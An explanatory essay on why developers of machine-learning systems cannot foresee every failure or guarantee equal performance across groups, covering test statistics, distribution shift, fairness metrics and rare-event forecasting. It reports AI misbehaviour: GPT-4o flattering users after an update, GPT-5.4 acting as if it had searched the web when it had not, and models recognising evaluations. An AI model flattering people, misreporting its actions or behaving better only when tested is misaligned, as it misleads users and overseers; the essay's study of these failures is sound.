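# Why developers of machine-learning systems cannot foresee every failure or guarantee equal performance for every group

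## What does it mean for a machine-learning system to fail, or to serve a group worse?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. In ordinary programming, an engineer writes the rules, such as "reject the form if the date of birth is missing." In machine learning, engineers collect past cases, choose a mathematical formula with many settings, and run a training procedure that adjusts the settings until the formula's outputs fit those cases. The trained formula is the model. The system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as the screen a caseworker reads and the rule that turns a score into a decision. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, welfare agencies use them to select claims for investigation, and hospitals use them to read scans.

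Many current models use deep learning, in which data pass through layers of simple connected units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), when the model makes a mistake in training, the algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units. Nobody writes the resulting rules, and researchers still poorly understand how large models work internally. Developers therefore learn what a model does mostly by testing it on cases and counting the errors.

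### What a test score covers

A model with enough settings can memorise its training cases, so counting its errors on those cases would make it look more accurate than it is. Developers therefore hold some cases back for testing. Suppose an employer has records of 10,000 past hires and how each one turned out. The developer trains a model on 8,000 of them and tests it on the other 2,000. If it gets 92% of those right, that is decent evidence of how well it would do on another record from the same source.

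A lot hangs on "the same pile". Standard theory assumes what *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as a contract: training and test examples come from one distribution, meaning one source that produces the same sorts of cases in the same proportions. Call that source P, and call the cases the system meets in use Q. The error rate in use then splits into three parts:

error on Q = error on the test set + (error on P − error on the test set) + (error on Q − error on P)

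The first bracket is the effect of chance in drawing the test cases, and a bigger test set shrinks it. The second bracket is the effect of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data on which developers built or tested a system and the cases it handles in use. More test cases from P don't shrink this second effect, and a developer can draw conclusions about it only by knowing how Q relates to P.

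*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports how much worse classifiers can do on data from unfamiliar sources. The classifiers were built to spot malicious prompts, meaning instructions written to make a language model misbehave. They were scored by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. One classifier scored 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same datasets as its training data, but 0.912 when an entire dataset was kept out of training and used as the test. It therefore misordered about 3 pairs in 1,000 on familiar sources and about 88 in 1,000 on unfamiliar ones. It had picked up quirks of the individual datasets, and the ordinary held-out test contained the same quirks.

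*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that this is a general weakness of splitting one dataset at random, because any artefact in the data ends up in both parts. It cites work by Zech and colleagues on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where accuracy varied between hospitals and models could exploit information specific to a hospital.

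Even without such artefacts, a single score can be interpreted in two ways. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark (a standard test set) from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

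Engineers already test self-driving cars for a stated range of roads, places, weather and traffic, and any claim beyond that range needs new evidence. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) extends this principle to every deployed system, treating a claim such as "92% accurate" as incomplete unless it specifies the users and conditions it covers.

### Failures and failure modes

A working product is hard to define. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, considered several definitions and found problems with each. One is fitness for the intended use, but sometimes no product could serve that use. Another is meeting the vendor's specification, but the vendor may have specified the wrong thing. A third, meeting everyone's expectations, covers far more than performance. The researchers instead classified failures, using 283 reported cases from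 2012 to 2021.

One of their examples shows how a failure mode, a distinct way in which a system goes wrong, differs from a wrong output. Someone asked Google's search engine what to do during a seizure, and it returned advice on what *not* to do because the language model involved handled negation badly. The failure mode was the trouble with negation, which could also have spoiled an answer about burns or poisoning. An engineer who corrects the seizure answer by hand removes that one wrong output but does not fix the failure mode.

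A system can also work well overall but badly for some people. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), a study based on interviews with product teams, used a working definition of unfairness as a system performing differently for different groups in ways that people may consider undesirable. A group is a set of people who share a characteristic such as sex, age, ethnicity, language or disability. A subgroup is a smaller group defined by two or more characteristics together, such as women over 60, or darker-skinned women, for whom the 2018 Gender Shades audit found face-analysis products least accurate. The groups that matter are not always the usual demographic ones. One technical director told Holstein and colleagues that, for software that grades essays, the important divide may be whether the writer is a native speaker.

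### A worked example

A hypothetical hiring tool recommends applicants for interview. Of 1,000 applicants, 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B. The example assumes a record of whether each applicant suits the job, although no real employer could know this. A recommendation is called a positive, and it is a true positive if the applicant suits the job.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
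| True positives: suited, recommended | 380 | 48 | 428 |
| False positives: unsuited, recommended | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| False negatives: suited, rejected | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| True negatives: unsuited, rejected | 380 | 108 | 488 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The tool is right about 428 + 488 = 916 people, or 91.6%. This aggregate result, an average over everyone, looks good, but the tool is right about 95% of group A and only 78% of group B. The difference is larger among suited applicants, where the tool rejects 5% of those in group A (20 of 400) and 40% of those in group B (32 of 80). The average stays high despite the worse results for group B because four in five applicants belong to group A.

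The average also depends on the mix of groups among applicants. If the next 1,000 applicants are split evenly between the groups, and the tool performs as before within each, overall accuracy drops to 86.5%. *From Approximation to Emergence* classifies this change as subpopulation shift, a type of distribution shift.

The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool recommends. Here the tool recommends 400 of 800 people in group A (50%) and 60 of 200 in group B (30%). The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, which for group B is 30/50 = 0.6. Under the "four-fifths rule", US employment guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the ratio doesn't account for who suited the job. The base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, is 50% in group A and 40% in group B, so a tool that made no errors would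 have a ratio of 0.8. This tool's errors lower it to 0.6.

Two further rates concern false positives, and people often confuse them. The false positive rate is the share of people the tool wrongly picked among everyone for whom the predicted outcome is false. The tool picked 20 of 400 unsuited applicants in group A (5%) and 12 of 120 in group B (10%). The false discovery rate is the share of the tool's picks that were wrong. Of the 400 applicants it picked in group A, 20 were unsuited (5%), as were 12 of the 60 it picked in group B (20%).

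The rate that matters most depends on how the system is used. A false positive in hiring gives an unsuited applicant an interview, which does the applicant little harm, but a false positive in fraud detection means an innocent person is accused. Raji and colleagues recount that Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud. One of the people accused had to file for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear him. The false positive rate is an honest claimant's risk of being accused, while the false discovery rate is the share of innocent people on the list of flagged names that an official reads.

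Real employers cannot fill in this table because they see how people perform only after hiring them. They would have no record of how the 32 suited applicants whom the tool rejected in group B would have performed. The records they do have are also flawed because, as Mukundan and colleagues describe, ratings of employees reflect tasks and supervision as well as the employee's own work.

The legal status of the 0.8 threshold is uncertain. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) applies. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda scheduled a final rule rescinding them for November 2026, with effect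 from January 2027. According to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), employers would remain liable for practices that fall more harshly on one group even without the guidelines. The impact ratio could also still be used to compare outcomes.

### When the answers are open-ended

A hiring tool gives a yes-or-no answer, so every case has one of four outcomes: a correct yes, a wrong yes, a correct no or a wrong no. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, perform many kinds of task and answer in free text, so someone has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can measure how often errors occur.

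Summaries of medical records show how that decision can change the verdict on a system. A model that rewrites "possible drug reaction" as "drug allergy" produces a fluent sentence but turns a tentative observation into an established condition. Mukundan and colleagues report an evaluation of GPT-4, now an old model, on 100 emergency-department visits. It found invented content in 42% of the summaries and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, yet average potential harm was low. Whether the system failed nearly half the time or did fairly well depends on whether it is judged by its errors or by their potential harm, and the data cannot settle which standard to use.

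How well a system works also depends on the person using it. Mukundan and colleagues describe a study of 1,298 people in which participants who used a language model identified medical conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone. Some users left out information, the models misinterpreted some of what users provided, and users did not always follow good recommendations.

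Developers also have no obvious population of inputs to sample from. What people type next depends on the last answer, the interface and the job at hand, and Mukundan and colleagues argue that past conversations alone cannot identify the process that will produce future ones. The same question can also get different answers on different occasions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the tendency of systems to do better in pre-release tests than in real conditions. Researchers at Princeton University reached a similar view of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, after more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 leading models, though they call their findings preliminary.

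Comparing groups also gets harder. Some disparities are still easy to find, such as the tendency, noted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for performance to decline in languages other than English. But a selection rate has no clear meaning when the output is a lesson plan, and the relevant group might be the users or the people the text describes. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) reviews the technical definitions of fairness and concludes that each either does not extend logically to general-purpose models or is infeasible in practice, given the many combinations of populations, uses and sensitive characteristics. That conclusion concerns the model as a whole. If an employer uses a chatbot to accept or reject applicants, the answers are again yes or no, and the four boxes apply.

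### Three meanings of "cannot"

Developers and researchers often explain failures after release by saying that no developer can list every failure mode in advance, or that no developer can guarantee equal performance for all groups. On the first point, the documentation for Meta's Llama 4 model, as summarised by ConductAtlas, concedes that testing could not cover all scenarios. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) says that testing before release cannot fully anticipate how systems will behave in complex social settings. Both claims may well be true, but "cannot" covers three rather different situations.

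Some things are impossible in principle. One example from statistics is what Mukundan and colleagues call non-identifiability, where two explanations imply exactly the same observations, so those observations cannot show which one is true. A thousand reported cases of a disease could mean 10,000 infections of which doctors detect a tenth, or 2,000 of which they detect half. More case reports of the same kind would not show which is true, but a blood survey might, so the impossibility depends on the kind of evidence. Other limits come from arithmetic. For example, one proof shows that certain measures of fairness cannot generally all hold at once when base rates differ.

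Some things are possible but too expensive to be reasonable. A chatbot researcher told Holstein and colleagues that user studies at the researcher's workplace had eight or ten participants at a time, which cannot represent everybody. A larger study could represent users better but would cost more. Such limits depend on money, data and access, and Raji and colleagues observe that a task may be practically impossible for some developers but not others.

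Sometimes nobody tried to prevent these problems. Holstein and colleagues also surveyed 267 practitioners, and 36% said their team did not prioritise fairness at all. Roughly one in four were asked how accurate it was to say their team ran automated fairness tests, and only 20% of those answered "very" or "extremely". These answers date from 2019, and practice may have changed since. A clearer example is Idaho, which set out in 2011 to build a formula for setting Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its builders had to discard two-thirds of their records because of entry errors and data that made no sense, and they went ahead with the rest, although existing statistical methods were enough to reveal the problem.

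A single failure can combine these. Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector in 2014 because a feature that let people silence it with a wave could switch it off by accident. No sensor recognises a wave with complete accuracy, so some mistakes were unavoidable. Raji and colleagues blame the lack of a failsafe, which the company could have built.

Other people may find problems after release that the developer missed. A user report is an account of a problem from someone who uses the system or is affected by its decisions. An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria, and an outside audit is one done by people independent of the system's developer and operator. Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of a system after release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define the post-release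 stage as beginning once the system is in at least partial working use.

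## How much can a clean test record prove?

The best result a developer can get before release is a test with no failures. Suppose a developer runs a chatbot through 10,000 test conversations about medicines, checks every answer for wrong doses, and finds none. The true failure rate may be zero, or it may be low enough that no failures happened to occur during the test. A short calculation shows how high that rate could be.

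### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is p, each test passes with probability 1 − p. If the tests are also independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the odds of another, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of 10,000 passes in a row is about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record is strong evidence against a rate that high. With a rate of 0.01%, the chance is 37%, so a clean record would not be surprising.

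Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They look for the failure rate at which a clean record would turn up only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result is called the "rule of three". After n clean tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 10,000 clean tests, that is 0.03%. If people use the chatbot a million times a day, it could still give up to about 300 wrong doses a day.

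The 0.03% figure is an upper limit, not a prediction. The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate of 0.03% or more would pass all 10,000 tests at most one time in twenty. By the same formula, a developer needs about 3/p clean tests to rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, or 4.6/p with 99% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed, 95% confidence | Clean tests needed, 99% confidence | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
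|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 1 |

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. After fixing the failure, a developer needs new tests to claim 3/n again. Rerunning the same 10,000 is not enough, because the fix was aimed at them. The limit is also higher for any part of the test set. If only 100 of the conversations were in Welsh, the failure rate for Welsh speakers could be 3% even if none of them failed.

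### Repeated tests and untypical tests

Developers often build large test sets by rewording a smaller number of questions. Suppose the 10,000 conversations are 100 questions, each worded 100 ways, and the chatbot gets either every version of a question right or every version wrong. The developer has then run only 100 independent tests, and the limit is 3%, or 30,000 failures a day.

Real models fall somewhere between that extreme and full independence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. The rewordings kept the meaning but could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimated probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 model went from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording.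 So testing a reworded question gives a developer some new information, but the developer can't know in advance how much.

Failures also cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) examined school maths problems whose numbers can vary, and found that a small set of inputs caused failures at disproportionately high rates. The rule of three still holds if the tests are a random sample of all inputs, but a tester who works from a few templates can miss the whole cluster.

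The rule also assumes no distribution shift between the tests and real use. If 1% of real conversations concern a drug that never appears in the tests, and the chatbot always gets the dose wrong, its failure rate is at least 1%, no matter how many tests it passes. Passing tests that are deliberately harder than real use is reassuring, but the results don't translate into a failure rate for ordinary users.

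A test of a recent language model can be unrepresentative of real use simply because it looks like a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. A model that can tell the difference doesn't necessarily act on it, but if it behaves better when it recognises a test, its clean record shows only how it behaves when tested.

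### Failure rates too low to test for

The same arithmetic applies to aviation software. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered software whose failure could kill people, such as flight controls. The usual requirement was a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights runs for about 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1,141,550 years on average to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

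One way around this is to find bugs, fix them, and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from a program whose failure probability per input was 98% after the first repair and under 0.08% after the sixth. A line fitted to the logarithms of these figures implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate. Finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years of running time.

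Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 inputs would fail together once in 10 billion if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli objected that no experiment could establish independence at rates that low.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for critical software were often at or beyond the limits of the state of the art, and that there was usually no rigorous demonstration that the software had met them. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later described the levels of reliability that anyone could claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

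Testing can still show that a system meets a less demanding standard. Butler and Finelli's enormous figures are for systems that handle ten inputs a second and must almost never fail. The same calculation gave 1.32 years of testing for a system that takes one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to test each one. A welfare-screening tool is closer to that system than to an autopilot. It can process 30,000 old claims quickly, and doing so without an error would rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

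Butler and Finelli note that testers must also determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For a welfare tool, someone has to establish the truth about 30,000 claims. Testers of a hiring tool can't establish whether its rejections were correct, because the rejected applicants never did the job.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Models with the same test score can also behave differently after release. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in ways the data don't reveal.

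Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine and sends everyone else to the radiology department. One model learns to detect pneumonia from the lungs, while another learns to recognise images from the portable machine. Both might classify 92% of the held-out images correctly, because sick lungs and the portable machine nearly always go together in those images. At a clinic that uses a portable machine for everybody, the second model would be close to useless. Accidents of training, such as the model's random initial settings, may determine which of the two a developer gets.

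More images from the same hospital would hardly help. It would help to run a stress test that deliberately breaks the link, for example by collecting portable X-rays of healthy people, but such a test exposes only the shortcut that the tester suspected.

More recently, Angell and colleagues found a related problem in language models. They put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests. They first took one answer per request, choosing the most likely next word at every step. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests. The researchers then drew 10,000 answers per request, with the usual randomness in word choice. Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

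The models tied on the short test, which didn't reveal the gap between them. They come from different companies, so this isn't underspecification in the strict sense. For many requests, a harmful answer was very rare but possible, and a user who keeps asking may eventually get one. The figures don't mean that most answers were harmful.

### Forecasting from near misses

The best reply to the rule of three rests on those small probabilities. The rule only counts passes and failures, so a pass counts the same whether the system had a 10% chance of failing that test or a one-in-a-billion chance. A developer who also measures how close the system came to failing each test has much more information.

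Jones, Tong and colleagues built a forecasting method on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They start with one unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. For each test query they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. Then they measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and extend the trend to the number expected after release.

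Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (10^−6), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 (10^−4). A tenfold increase in queries has then shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The extrapolation assumes that each further tenfold increase also shrinks the exponent by a third.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
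|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | about 1 in 15 (forecast) |

The 1,000 tests would almost certainly have produced a clean record, yet the forecast is that some queries will get the dangerous answer fairly often. The assumption behind this forecast comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores.

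To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, used a small part as the test set, and treated the rest as use after release. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of sample sizes and models, forecasts for the riskiest query were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low, making a model look safer than it was, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

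A factor of ten either way is a wide margin, but the rule of three can't be used to estimate the rate of unseen failures even that closely. Most of the experiments measured only the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, 75% of the method's predictions were correct about when the riskiest query would have more than a 50% chance of success.

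Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, but a popular chatbot can receive far more than 1,000 times as many queries as its test set contains. They also assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same source. Even when they do, rare kinds of input can make the forecast wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a dangerous prompt that occurs once in 100 million. Ten billion uses would include about a hundred such prompts, but a test set of a million would probably include none, so the line fitted to the test scores would describe only the other prompts.

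They found this kind of underestimate with real data too. Using user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. To reduce the error, they trained the model itself so that its worst cases became easier to predict. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

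Other researchers deliberately make failures more common, then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal signals to produce an unsafe version and sample answers from it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With this weighting, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals and another model to judge which answers are harmful. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* applies similar weighting to the choice of test questions, concentrating on the clusters where failures occur.

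*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rate of a rare event in stages, without access to the model's internals. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce a runaway one, the runaway rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts are artificial and built from another model's vocabulary, so the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

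Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, though so far only for single word-pieces in very small models. They note that some existing estimators return exactly zero for the rarest events, which gives the false reassurance that such methods should prevent.

The most serious limit of all these forecasts is that someone has to name the behaviour first. Jones and colleagues must define the unwanted output before they can measure how close a query came to producing it. A developer who never considered that a system might give wrong doses can't measure near misses for them, however good the extrapolation.

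### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation partly avoids this limit. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, remove that model's last answer, and have the unreleased model write a new one. An automated audit searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. Using real conversations also makes the test harder for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled the simulated conversations as evaluations about as often as it did real conversations.

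OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, though this comparison rests on only 13 cases. The median error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5.

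For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

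Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find something new. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the team later ran the audit on a simulation of that release, the audit detected it. This evidence is limited to one fairly common behaviour, tested in hindsight.

For rarer behaviour, a clean record again gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. After GPT-5.4's release, the team audited about 700,000 real answers and found no new kind of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, the limit would be 0.0004%. But the team wanted at least ten sightings of a new behaviour before relying on the audit to notice it, and allowed for up to ten new kinds, which raised the limit to 0.00286%, or about 29 cases a day at a million uses a day. That limit assumes the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs ten times. OpenAI doesn't expect its pre-release simulation to measure anything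 rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A simulation of one million conversations would miss a failure that happens once in 10 million about nine times in ten.

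## Why do developers miss whole kinds of failure?

A test has two parts, an input and a check on the output. In the medicines example, the developer asked a chatbot 10,000 questions and checked the answers for wrong doses. Suppose the chatbot gets every dose right but also congratulates anyone who says they have stopped taking their pills. It would pass all 10,000 tests, and would still pass if there were 10 million, because the developer checks only the doses.

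A developer can miss a failure mode because no test contains the input that triggers it, or because a test contains the input but nobody checks for the resulting failure. Adding more tests of the same kinds fixes neither problem. When the check is missing, the developer's records may already include the failure, marked as a pass.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic (too eager to please). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users reported that it had endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

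OpenAI's engineers often test many small changes to training one by one, merge them into a single model, and then evaluate that model for release. The changes in this update included better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data.

The feedback came from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, "reward signals" rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added the thumbs data as a new reward signal. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change in the update had looked beneficial alone, but that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

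Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while user feedback gives the frank answer 6 and the flattering one 9. Suppose three changes each move a fifth of the total weight from the main signal to user feedback.

| Changes made | Weight on user feedback | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
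| Any one | 20% | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Any two | 40% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 60% | 6.8 | 7.4 |

Training favours flattery over the frank answer only when all three changes are made together, so an engineer who tests them one or two at a time will not see the failure.

Combination can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI did evaluate the merged model. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users but also covered sensitive topics such as suicide and health. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other people's. The users who got the new model seemed to like it.

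Expert testers also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had asked these testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the process.

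The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well on that measure.

OpenAI released the new version because its numbers were good, even though a few testers were uneasy about it. It later described the decision as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the harm, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

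The company also found that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Testers who expect people to use the model for office work have little reason to check for flattery, which is a nuisance in an answer about a spreadsheet but can be dangerous in an answer about medication.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.

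### Parts that work separately

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) tried to count how often developers overlook a whole kind of failure, which one company's account of one mistake can't show. Wu used a much smaller system, a personal assistant built on language models that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. Wu designed and operates it, with Anthropic's Claude as a programming assistant. Between April and June 2026, the system had 22 incidents in which something went wrong while every automated indicator stayed green.

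In one case, the assistant finished a task and wrote "task complete" in a file that it named HEARTBEAT.md. The underlying software reserves that name. If the file contains any text, the software tells the model to reply with a short code whenever nothing needs attention, and another component deletes the code from outgoing messages. The owner received no replies for 13 hours, even though every component worked as its designers intended.

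Wu repeatedly found that failures came from how simple parts interacted. The 4,286 automated tests covered the parts, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Forty jobs make 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, and a tester will think of only a few of them. Sometimes the tests repeated the programmer's mistake. For example, one component passed 12 tests on text with a heading style that the live system never produced.

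Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and asked whether the system's internal audit, a daily run of automated checks, could have caught each one.

| Finding | Incidents, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The existing audit would have fully prevented the incident | 0 |
| The existing audit would have given partial warning | 2 |
| The cause lay in a dimension the audit had never considered | 12 |
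| Guards added afterwards block the same class of incident, at least by half | 13 |

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu studied only failures that had slipped past the automated checks, which almost guaranteed a low score. The 12 is more informative because it suggests that using the existing checks more diligently would seldom have helped. But it comes from one system over a few weeks, and the system's two operators, Wu and the AI assistant, made the judgments without independent raters. Wu doesn't claim that the frequencies apply elsewhere.

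The 13 show that such checks are good at stopping a known failure from coming back, though a quick repair was not enough. Wu's team removed a wrong output by fixing a missing line of code in one place, but two days later an automated tool introduced the same omission in eight others. Dealing with the failure mode took a scan of the whole codebase. Once Wu had turned the lesson into such a scan, no recorded failure had recurred by the end of the study.

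Checks can also cause failures or fail to work. Wu built a tool to keep the system's settings in line with its records, and the tool caused three incidents. Another 67 checks had passed for months without running any code because their labels were mismatched. After adding each check, Wu now breaks the system on purpose to make sure the check raises an alarm.

### What a team doesn't know

Early evidence on blind spots comes from Holstein and colleagues, who interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at ten large companies. Several teams held meetings to imagine what could go wrong, but this method depends on who attends. One developer worked on a product that recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major stars from others. The developer pointed out that nobody on the team knew what all of the missing celebrities looked like, which made it hard to fix the problem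 by adding photographs.

In the survey, 51% of respondents said it was "very" or "extremely" accurate that their teams often discovered serious fairness problems only after release, despite running user studies. Among those who said their team had never found such a problem, 80% suspected they might have missed some. An engineer working on image classification told the interviewers that you find out "if someone raises hell online".

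The researchers recruited participants through contacts and through teams whose products had attracted bad press. They thought these participants might have been unusually motivated. If so, the typical team in 2019 was probably doing less than the participants' teams to find its blind spots.

Some people in the study did not regard blind spots as inevitable. Interviewees said their companies tended to address fairness problems after customers complained, but searched for security flaws before customers found them.

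### Pressure to ship

That difference is partly due to what companies reward. Most of the people Holstein and colleagues interviewed said their employers didn't generally reward work on fairness, and many did it in their own time. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness "a lot" or "a great deal" of priority.

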